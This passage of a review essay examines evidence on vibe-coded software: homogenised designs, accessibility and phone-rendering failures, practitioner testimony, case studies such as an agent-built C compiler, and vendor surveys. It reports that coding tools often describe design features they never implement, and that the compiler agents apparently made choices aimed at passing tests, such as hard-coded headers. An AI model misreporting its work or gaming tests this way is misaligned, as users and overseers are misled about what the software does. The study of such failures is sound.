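Those narrow ranges mean that every pair of tools was about equally far apart, which would also be true of five tools with unrelated styles. Judging whether the average visual difference of 0.137 is small requires a comparison with people's designs, which Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge they did not have. They also barred the tools from using outside libraries, which may have made the pages more alike.

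Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, examine why people accept the default look, but do not measure how similar the designs are. They read 63 sources, 13 of them academic, tried six tools and sorted the potential harms into seven types, from stereotyped designs to security and legal problems. In their account, the first request and the later rounds of feedback matter most. A short request leaves most of the design to the model, the result looks professional, and a beginner has little reason or confidence to challenge it.

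When Shin and colleagues had models design a website for a Japanese retail chain, the models produced a minimalist page and a justification that cited cultural preference, although earlier research found that Japanese web design tends to pack in more information. Shin and colleagues propose "productive friction", in which the user answers questions about the design before the tool writes any code. The owner of a café in São Paulo, for example, might choose from several local styles. The proposal is reasonable, but they haven't tested it. They also warn that future models will train on these pages and narrow the range of designs further, which is a prediction.

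Other work suggests that the sameness comes largely from defaults. In *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025), 194 design and web professionals made 4,075 blind comparisons of pages generated by ten tools in August 2025. The weaker tools used generic templates with repeated card grids and the same blue buttons, while the better ones produced distinctive typography and planned layouts. Several of the tools probably run on the same models, so the look seems to depend partly on each tool's instructions and templates.

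*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) also reports that generated pages converge on one look, and describes a method that made them more varied for every model tested. In *WebViSE* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues extracted 864 design techniques from 850 existing websites and gave suitable ones to seven models along with each request. In blind comparisons, people preferred the pages made with these techniques for every model, by 12 to 34 percentage points. Specific techniques from real sites apparently help a strong model more than general advice does. In the paper's example, a popular set of general design advice led Claude Opus 5 to produce a page similar to the one it made without advice.

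A detector built on today's patterns will usually miss generated software whose maker supplied a distinctive style, so it mostly finds software whose maker accepted the defaults.

### How good the surface is

People tend to like generated pages. In *Generative UI* (2026), Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues at Google Research compared five ways of answering the same request, such as "explain fractals" or a memory game. They took 92 requests that people had sent to a public chatbot comparison site, and two raters judged each pair of answers. As in chess, a higher rating means more wins against strong opponents.

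| Answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Website by a hired expert | 1800 |
| Web page generated by the model | 1736 |
| Formatted chatbot answer with headings and lists | 1438 |
| Top search result | 1352 |
| Plain text | 1174 |

Raters preferred the generated page to the formatted chatbot answer in 82.8% of comparisons. When they compared the generated page with the expert's website, they chose the generated page in 35.3% of cases, the expert's in 50.0% and neither in the rest. Models gained this ability fairly recently. In a separate test, 29% of pages by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash contained errors, while pages by Gemini 2.5 and 3 contained none.

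The experts were independent web developers whom Google encouraged to use AI tools, so this isn't a comparison with purely human work. Google's system also had detailed instructions, access to image generation and search, and programs that repair common errors, which a beginner typing one sentence might not have. The pages were one-off answers to questions, and raters said which one they liked, which is a good test of a page's surface but a weak test of the underlying code.

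Rusia and colleagues also found in their newer comparison that generated software is good on the surface, since most models met at least 96% of a brief's requirements. The most common failures were missing controls for a task named in the brief and sample figures that didn't add up.

Tests that operate the page give less consistent results, and whether a polished page is found to work depends heavily on how thorough the test is. Sun and colleagues ran the seven models without guidance on two benchmarks. On Cookie-Bench, the models scored about as well for function (92 to 98 out of 100) as for appearance (91 to 96). On WebGen-Bench, which checks specific operations in a browser, the same models scored 46% to 58%.

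### What the tool says it built

Many tools explain their design choices while they work, which can make a page look more carefully made than it is. Imteyaz and colleagues tested whether the explanations were true. They collected every checkable statement, such as a promise of tabs that work from the keyboard, and two people compared each with the finished interface:

*fidelity = (statements fully carried out + ½ × statements partly carried out) ÷ all statements*

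The average was 0.75. Claude scored highest at 0.87 and Firebase Studio lowest at 0.53. The average was 0.66 for tasks mainly about how the interface behaves, such as a booking form.

A score of 0.75 means that between 25% and 50% of the statements were not fully carried out, and at most 25% were missing altogether. A quarter could have been false and the rest true, or half true and half partly true. Imteyaz and colleagues summarise the score as roughly 25% of the stated reasoning not being implemented, which isn't quite what the formula measures.

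They also built two unstated design principles into each request. A reservation form, for example, should let people correct a mistake. Across all tasks, the tools followed 54% of the principles. Among the 16 that concerned behaviour, ChatGPT followed six, Claude, Bolt and v0 followed one each, and Firebase Studio followed none. These are older results, from a paper published in July 2026, and the ban on libraries made such behaviour more work to build. But the pattern resembles that in the security audit, where more than half of the flaws broke a rule the request never mentioned.

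### Phones, keyboards and screen readers

A page can also look finished to its maker but fail for visitors who use a different device or can't use a mouse. In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems to copy web pages from screenshots, then opened the copies in nine combinations of browser and device. Of the 203 generated pages, 139 (68%) broke in at least one combination, compared with 24 of 60 human-written pages (40%).

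This is one of the few results in the field with a human comparison group, and the gap between human and generated pages widens when the two are matched more closely. The human pages all came from one collection of examples, and generated copies of pages from that collection's harder set failed 74 times out of 95, or 78%. Failure rates ranged from 26% for v0 to 100% for the worst system, and how closely a copy resembled the original was only weakly related to whether it broke.

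Nearly all the failures appeared when the device changed, not the browser. In 46% of cases the cause was a missing line of code that tells a phone to fit the page to its screen. Somebody who checks the page only on a laptop won't notice the problem, because the page looks fine there.

Unlike in ordinary vibe coding, the models received a picture of a page and instructions to copy it, so nothing indicated that the page also had to work on a phone. Most were older models, such as GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

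Newer models show a similar pattern in accessibility, or whether people with disabilities can use a site. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. A script clicked through each site's functions while three accessibility checkers examined its pages.

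Eighty of the 90 sites passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility violations, with an average of about 80 affected elements per site. Every site had text with too little contrast against its background. In 58, some controls lacked a name or role that a screen reader (a program that reads pages aloud) could announce. Eighteen of the 30 course catalogues had scrolling areas that a keyboard couldn't reach.

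In one of the failures, a button on a catalogue showed the words "EpochHistory, in context", but its hidden name was "Go to course catalog". Someone using voice control would say the words on the screen, and the button might not respond.

Huq and colleagues combine the violations into a score:

*score = 100 × (1 − (share of elements with a violation + share of criteria violated) ÷ 2)*

A site that has violations in 14% of its elements and breaks 10% of the criteria scores 88, which is about average. Even on a site with a score this high, a single unnamed button can stop somebody from finishing a task.

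Counts of violations are also a poor guide to how hard a site is to use. Three blind people each tested the same six sites, two from each project. The agent had built one site in each pair with extra accessibility instructions. Among the sites built without those instructions, each tester reported two or three problems on a travel journal with 25 faulty elements, but five to ten on a meal planner with only 15. Part of the reason must be that low contrast, the most common violation, doesn't affect someone who can't see the screen.

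Accessibility came up at least once in nearly half of the runs with readable reasoning, but no agent ran an accessibility test. When the team gave the agents a widely used set of accessibility instructions, the average score on 24 matched sites rose from 88.06 to 92.13, but the share of functional tests passed fell from 97.4% to 78.4%. Instructions that dealt only with contrast cut the share of elements with contrast violations from 12.5% to 4.0%, and the share of functional tests passed fell by only about three points. No site became fully accessible with either set of instructions.

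Huq and colleagues didn't test any human-written sites, so their study can't show that vibe coding makes accessibility worse. They cite earlier research in which code written by models was slightly more accessible than code written by people, though still poor. Their results show that a site can pass all its functional tests and still be unusable for some people with disabilities, a problem its maker is unlikely to notice.

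### Signs and defects

A sign suggests who or what made a page, while a defect harms somebody who uses it. Discussions of "AI slop" often treat the two as the same thing, but they overlap only in part:

| Feature | Who notices it | Sign of a model? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple gradient, headline in Inter | Everybody | Yes, a weak one | None |
| Faint grey text on a dark page | Most readers | Yes, it is on Krebs's list | Text that is hard to read |
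| No line that fits the page to a phone | Visitors on phones | Possibly | Tiny or cut-off text |
| Button without a name | People who use screen readers | Unknown | Blind visitors can't tell what it does |
| Missing access rule | Nobody, until someone requests another user's data | No, the page looks the same | Private data leaks |

A font can be a sign that a model generated a page and still be harmless. The broken access control in most of the audited VibeApps applications isn't visible on the page, and neither is a login that accepts any password. Low contrast is the clearest example of a feature that is both a sign of generated software and a defect, though it is a weak sign because people also choose pale grey text.

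Imteyaz and colleagues argue that the most serious failures are often the least visible, and that the people who rely on these tools are the least equipped to find those failures. The first claim fits the other studies. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a close visual match didn't predict that a page would work on a phone. Among Huq and colleagues' sites, those that worked better weren't more accessible.

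The look could still predict defects indirectly, because somebody who accepts the default design may also accept the default security. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be fairly easy to scan the sites in Krebs's three tiers for security and accessibility problems and compare the rates among sites of similar size.

Even if there were a link, it would probably weaken once people learned the signs. A maker can move a site from the high tier to the low one in a few minutes by telling the agent to avoid purple gradients and icon-topped cards, but that won't add a missing access rule.

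## What practitioners report, and what reviews of the literature conclude

People who build software with models can describe their motives, habits and particular incidents, including things a code scan can't detect, such as why they skipped a check or gave up on a project. Their accounts are less reliable evidence of how well the tools worked overall. In a randomised trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers worked on mature projects with the tools of early 2025. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, as *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) points out.

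### Why people vibe code, and what they skip

For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe collected 518 accounts from 101 blog posts, forum threads, articles and similar sources published between 2022 and 2025. They sorted the accounts by theme under four questions.

| Question | Most common themes, as a share of the accounts that address it |
|---|---|
| Why vibe code? | Speed 62%, access for people who can't program 14%, learning 11% |
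| What was it like? | Quick success 64%, repeated re-prompting 13%, breakdown or abandonment 11% |
| How good is the code? | Fast but flawed 68%, fragile or error-prone 19% |
| How did people check it? | Skipped checks 36%, tested or edited by hand 29%, trusted it without checking 18%, asked the AI to check 10% |

These percentages are shares of accounts, not of people, and each source supplied about five accounts on average. Some accounts aren't first-hand. For example, a commentator's remark that businesses often trust generated code uncritically counts as one account of uncritical trust.

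The 36% also doesn't show how often people skip checks, because the team included only sources with signs of vibe coding, such as using generated code unchanged or barely testing it, and excluded experienced developers who kept careful oversight. Given that selection, it is surprising that 29% of the accounts still describe testing or editing by hand.

The accounts are more useful for learning what builders think of the result. Only three of the 114 accounts about quality describe the code as clean. Many of these builders knew that the code was flawed and accepted it because it was quick to produce, although critics often assume that a polished surface fools the person who made it. Several sources also describe non-programmers who got stuck on an error they couldn't diagnose.

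People who receive generated code give a different account. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) examines online discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One commenter compared AI to offshoring, which gets the task done more cheaply but needs far more supervision. Others described managers who impose AI tools, and executives who respond to every technical problem by pasting in a chatbot's answer. A follow-up, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), gives the sample as 1,154 posts in 15 threads on Reddit and Hacker News, and describes the extra review work as an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who caused it.

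Searching for a pejorative term finds people with complaints, so these posts can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that some code goes unread because of pressure at work rather than carelessness, and a repository wouldn't record the reason.

### Three programs that models wrote

Testimony is easier to check when builders publish the program or a detailed record of how they made it. Three cases from 2026 do this:

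- Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run.
- Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, studied a service that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. One of them, a software engineering professor, had built it with Claude.
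- Weber and her colleagues describe an application, built by Weber, that proposes exam grades for a teacher to accept or change.

| Program | Size | Time | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | About 100,000 lines | Two weeks | Wrote the tests and instructions, then left the agents to work |
| Accessibility service | 420,000 lines, plus 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tooling | 12 weeks | Set goals, architecture and checks, and read almost none of the code |
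| Exam-grading application | About 9,000 lines, plus 804 tests | Three working days for the first version | Approved specifications and tried each change on real data, without line-by-line review |

The compiler is the best case for judging design, because outside engineers have examined it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

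Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, all 16 kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He solved this with a script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a few with the new compiler. If the result failed, the bug was in how the new compiler handled those few files, so each agent could work on a different bug.

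Carlini calls the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. New features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and he couldn't fully fix the remaining problems despite trying hard. The programs the compiler produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off.

Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the published code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He found the overall structure competent and close to a textbook design, like something a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He criticised decisions that seemed aimed at passing the tests: a toy code generator, an optimiser that re-reads finished assembly text, poor recovery from errors in the input, and hard-coded contents for the header files that C programs share. He considered the hard-coded headers the biggest problem because they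 suggest that the compiler won't work well beyond its test suite.

*An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026), a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes tests of the compiler on some small programs. It handled correct code well but was very poor at detecting code that breaks the language's rules. At least one optimisation did nothing, although the compiler contains code meant to perform it. This is superficial polish in the code rather than the interface, and someone reading a list of the compiler's features would have no reason to suspect the fault.

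A compiler is an unusually good task for agents because there are decades of public examples to learn from, large test suites and, in this case, a correct compiler to compare with. Most software has nothing like this, so its tests leave out more, and agents working to pass them have more room to go wrong. Carlini was also trying to find the limits of a model that newer ones have since replaced, so the particular flaws may not recur.

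The accessibility service is larger, and its builder chose not to read the code because he wanted to test whether other controls could keep the quality up. He couldn't have read it all anyway, since the project had 18,662 commits in 12 weeks, or over 200 a day. Several institutions use the service, which processes one of his slide decks in about a minute for roughly $1. Development cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for his salary and $2,000 for Claude subscriptions.

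The design decision that went worst was to have agents check other agents' work. The builder had written down the structural rules, such as which parts of the program may call which others, and agents audited the code against them. As the program grew, it became too large for one agent to take in. The audits became expensive and gave different answers on different runs, while the structure drifted away from the plan. He replaced the audits with a catalogue of each component's files and boundaries, and with ordinary programs that check the code against it.

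The builder at first relied on outside accessibility checkers, but users reported documents that passed them and had still lost some of their meaning. He later switched to custom checks based on the accessibility standard. By the end there were 577 project-specific checks, and the supporting material was 2.75 times as long as the product's own code. The project is essentially vibe coding in the strict sense, but it has little in common with Karpathy's weekend projects.

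Davis and colleagues say that one case can't show how often this would work. The builder is one of the researchers and had 16 years of professional experience. A colleague independently re-coded a sample of his incident notes, which tests how the team classified the incidents but not how good the software is. The builder also reports strained relationships and physical strain from obsessive use of the tools.

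Using agents to check everything can be expensive too. Michels and colleagues describe three developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent tool, who ran about 100 agents at once in 2026 to review every pull request, issue and commit. Their bill for 30 days was $1,305,088.81.

Weber and colleagues describe one design mistake in the exam-grading project. The developer wanted to move the scoring rules into one central part of the program. The assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and she gave way, so each screen kept its own copy of the rules. After she had a second grading method added that afternoon, the copies became inconsistent, and about 15 screens showed wrong or empty results without any error message. She had the rules moved into one place that night.

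People often accuse agents of the opposite, adding structure nobody needs. The advice here sounds sensible for a small program, and it might have been right if a second grading method had never been added. The harm came from repeating the rules, which a single shared module would have avoided without a full redesign. The problem also appeared within hours, while she still remembered the decision. In most projects it would have taken months, and the person who had to deal with it might not have known why the rules were in 15 places.

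Four features also passed all of the project's tests but failed in use, because the tests replaced the browser and the language model with stand-ins. In the most serious case, edits to one exam appeared in another. The developer found this fault by looking at the screen, after several hundred tests had passed. She was also the user and the expert on grading, so she could recognise a wrong result at once. A developer working for a client would have had to wait for someone else to notice.

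These three cases probably give too favourable a picture, because people seldom write papers about projects they abandoned. However, 11% of the experiences in *Vibe Coding in Practice* involve breakdown or abandonment.

### Adding features because they are cheap

Feature bloat comes from what people choose to add, whereas scope creep is a model making changes nobody asked for. A café owner with a working booking app might ask for loyalty points, a weather forecast and a newsletter because each takes ten minutes. The agent does what she asks, so comparing its changes with her requests would not reveal the bloat.

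Weber and colleagues point out that even if a feature costs nothing to build, somebody still has to pay for releasing, securing and supporting it. For example, a hypothetical feature might take ten days to build and two days a year to support for five years, or 20 days in total. If an agent cut the building time to one day, the total would still be 11 days.

When building a feature takes only a day, one worth 15 days of work to the business becomes worthwhile, though it wasn't before. A feature worth five days still isn't worthwhile once support is included, but it seems so to anyone who counts only the day of building. Faster coding should therefore lead to more features, some useful and some bloat. If agents also reduce support work, more of the added features will be worthwhile.

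The evidence for bloat is anecdotal. Weber's application grew from 41 small pieces of functionality after three days to 62 by July 2026, but she was its only user at the time and presumably wanted them. Davis and colleagues' service began with PowerPoint and spread to other document types, partly because colleagues asked for PDF support. Growth in response to demand isn't bloat. Lattner predicts that as code becomes easier to produce, people will build more software and choosing what to build will become the harder problem.

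Being able to produce code quickly can also help people get rid of bad features. Weber had specified a feedback report for students as a set of checkboxes, and the agent built it correctly. When she saw it, she realised that students needed readable explanations, and each new version took minutes. Whether quick code production leads to bloat may depend on whether people use it to replace features or only to add them.

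Nobody seems to have measured whether people use the features that teams add with agents. Repository studies show that projects add more lines after adopting agents, but those lines could be tests, duplicates or features that users had wanted for years. A better study would record how many people use each feature added in the year before and the year after a team adopts agents, and compare the team with similar teams that didn't adopt them. Many companies already log which parts of their products people click on, so the data may exist.

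### Surveys and the companies that pay for them

In November 2026 the software company Appian published a survey about the cost of AI-built applications. *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that 96% of respondents expect these applications to increase their organisation's technical debt, and that more than half expect deploying, supporting and maintaining them to take at least 20% of their innovation budget within two years.

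Appian sells a platform for building business applications, so it gains if companies decide that letting staff build separate programs with coding agents is too expensive. The results are also forecasts, though the headline on Shepherd's article presents them as having already happened. Nearly any new software adds some technical debt, so a respondent who expected a trivial increase could truthfully be among the 96%. The budget question is better because respondents had to give an amount, but without the same question about conventionally built software it's hard to say whether 20% is high.

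Still, people who run company systems see the support requests, and their expectations fit the maintenance problems that repository studies found. The survey is reasonable evidence that IT leaders are worried, but it is a poor measure of what the applications cost.

Companies with the opposite interest publish figures too. Lattner, whose own company sells AI software, cites a 2026 report from CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code automatically. In that report, the top 5% of teams nearly doubled their output in a year while the bottom half stagnated. The top 5% are the teams with the most output, whatever tools they use, so the figures don't show that the gap is between teams that use AI well and teams that don't, as Lattner concludes. Higher output isn't evidence of better software either.

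*Vibe Coding in Practice* cites Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, which found that 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools and about 46% distrusted the tools' output. Stack Overflow's question-and-answer site for programmers competes with chatbots, so the company has some interest in showing that developers distrust AI. The two results are compatible because developers can use a tool every day and still check its output.

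### What the Tampere review counted

Reviews of the literature pool many sources to try to get past individual interests. Siddeeq and colleagues recorded the direction each source reported for each outcome. The table includes only empirical sources that met their quality threshold and gave a direction. "Mixed" means a source reported both a gain and a loss on the same outcome, or a result that depended on conditions.

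| Outcome | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, short term | 34 | 14 | 4 | 3 | Weak |
| Code or interface quality, short term | 13 | 33 | 0 | 15 | Weak |
| Defects, short term | 2 | 9 | 0 | 15 | Weak |
| Maintainability, long term | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 | Weak |
| Productivity, long term | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Moderate |
| Quality, long term | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Moderate |

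An outcome is contested, and therefore labelled weak, if one source of sufficient quality reports a gain and another reports a loss, whatever the other sources report. Short-term productivity is labelled weak because of three negative findings, even though 34 of its 55 findings are positive. Two positive findings had the same effect on maintainability. Long-term quality is labelled moderate with only three findings. A small group of studies can avoid the weak label simply because it has fewer chances to include a disagreement.

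Siddeeq and colleagues also describe a looser rule, under which an outcome is contested only if at least 20% of the findings point in the minority direction. By that rule, only short-term quality in the table would still be contested. The evidence that maintainability suffers is therefore more consistent than the label "contested" suggests.

Even a consistent tally of studies doesn't measure the size of an effect, because it counts every study once regardless of how large its effect or sample is. If nine studies find that a tool speeds people up by 2%, and a tenth study of the same size finds that it slows them down by 40%, the tally is nine to one in favour, but the average effect is a slowdown of 2.2%. Real studies also differ in size, and a properly pooled average would give more weight to the precise ones. The sources in this review measure such different things that an average would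 mean little.

The findings behind the counts vary in other ways:

- **Measured or merely stated.** Of the 39 sources that report on long-term maintainability, including some that don't enter the table, 11 measured it, 11 relied on people's own reports and 17 only asserted it.
- **What the study was about.** Sources that evaluate models or tools measured outcomes more often than sources about people vibe coding. For short-term productivity, 21 of the 69 sources directly about the practice measured it.
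- **Who published it.** About 75% of the grey sources were positive on short-term productivity, against 57% of the peer-reviewed ones, leaving out findings of no effect.
- **How the reviewers read it.** When the second author independently checked the direction of every finding, he agreed with the first on 61%, or 0.47 after allowing for chance. They then settled the differences.

The tally also overlaps with the repository studies. It includes, as a negative finding on maintainability, the rise in warnings and complexity that Agarwal and colleagues measured, so it doesn't separately confirm their result.

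Opinion on productivity has become more mixed. In sources published up to October 2025, 10 of 13 findings were positive and none was negative. In later sources, by subtraction from the totals, 24 of 42 were positive and three were negative. Siddeeq and colleagues warn that their search method and the number of sources they found also differed between the two periods. The change could still be real, because early studies tended to time short tasks, while later ones had longer histories to examine.

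The review has less evidence on how to address the problems. Across its sources, people recommended or described safeguards such as tests and human review 272 times, but only 38 of those instances included an evaluation. Sixteen evaluations found a benefit, eight had mixed results, four found that the safeguard failed or left the problem in place, and ten stated no separate result. All four failures involved automated checks, including one case where code passed its functional tests but still had security problems.

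### Where the gains might stop

Michels and colleagues try to reconcile the slowdown METR measured with the rise in completed tasks in the experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. They suggest that the gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature projects, and that the results differ largely because the studies measured different kinds of code.

Their review isn't systematic. They followed the main headlines, searched the scientific literature and used AI to fill the gaps. They do grade their sources by trustworthiness. Of the 123 sources, 44 are papers, preprints or independent research reports, and 21 are vendor or community material, the kind of source they trust least.

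The conjecture fits METR's trial, whose participants worked on mature projects, and the three programs above, which were built from scratch and were at most a few months old when their builders described them. But the trial also used older tools and measured time instead of completed tasks, so the age of the code is only one possible explanation. No study in their collection was designed to test it. A direct test would give the same developers comparable tasks on new and mature projects and randomly assign which tasks they do with AI.
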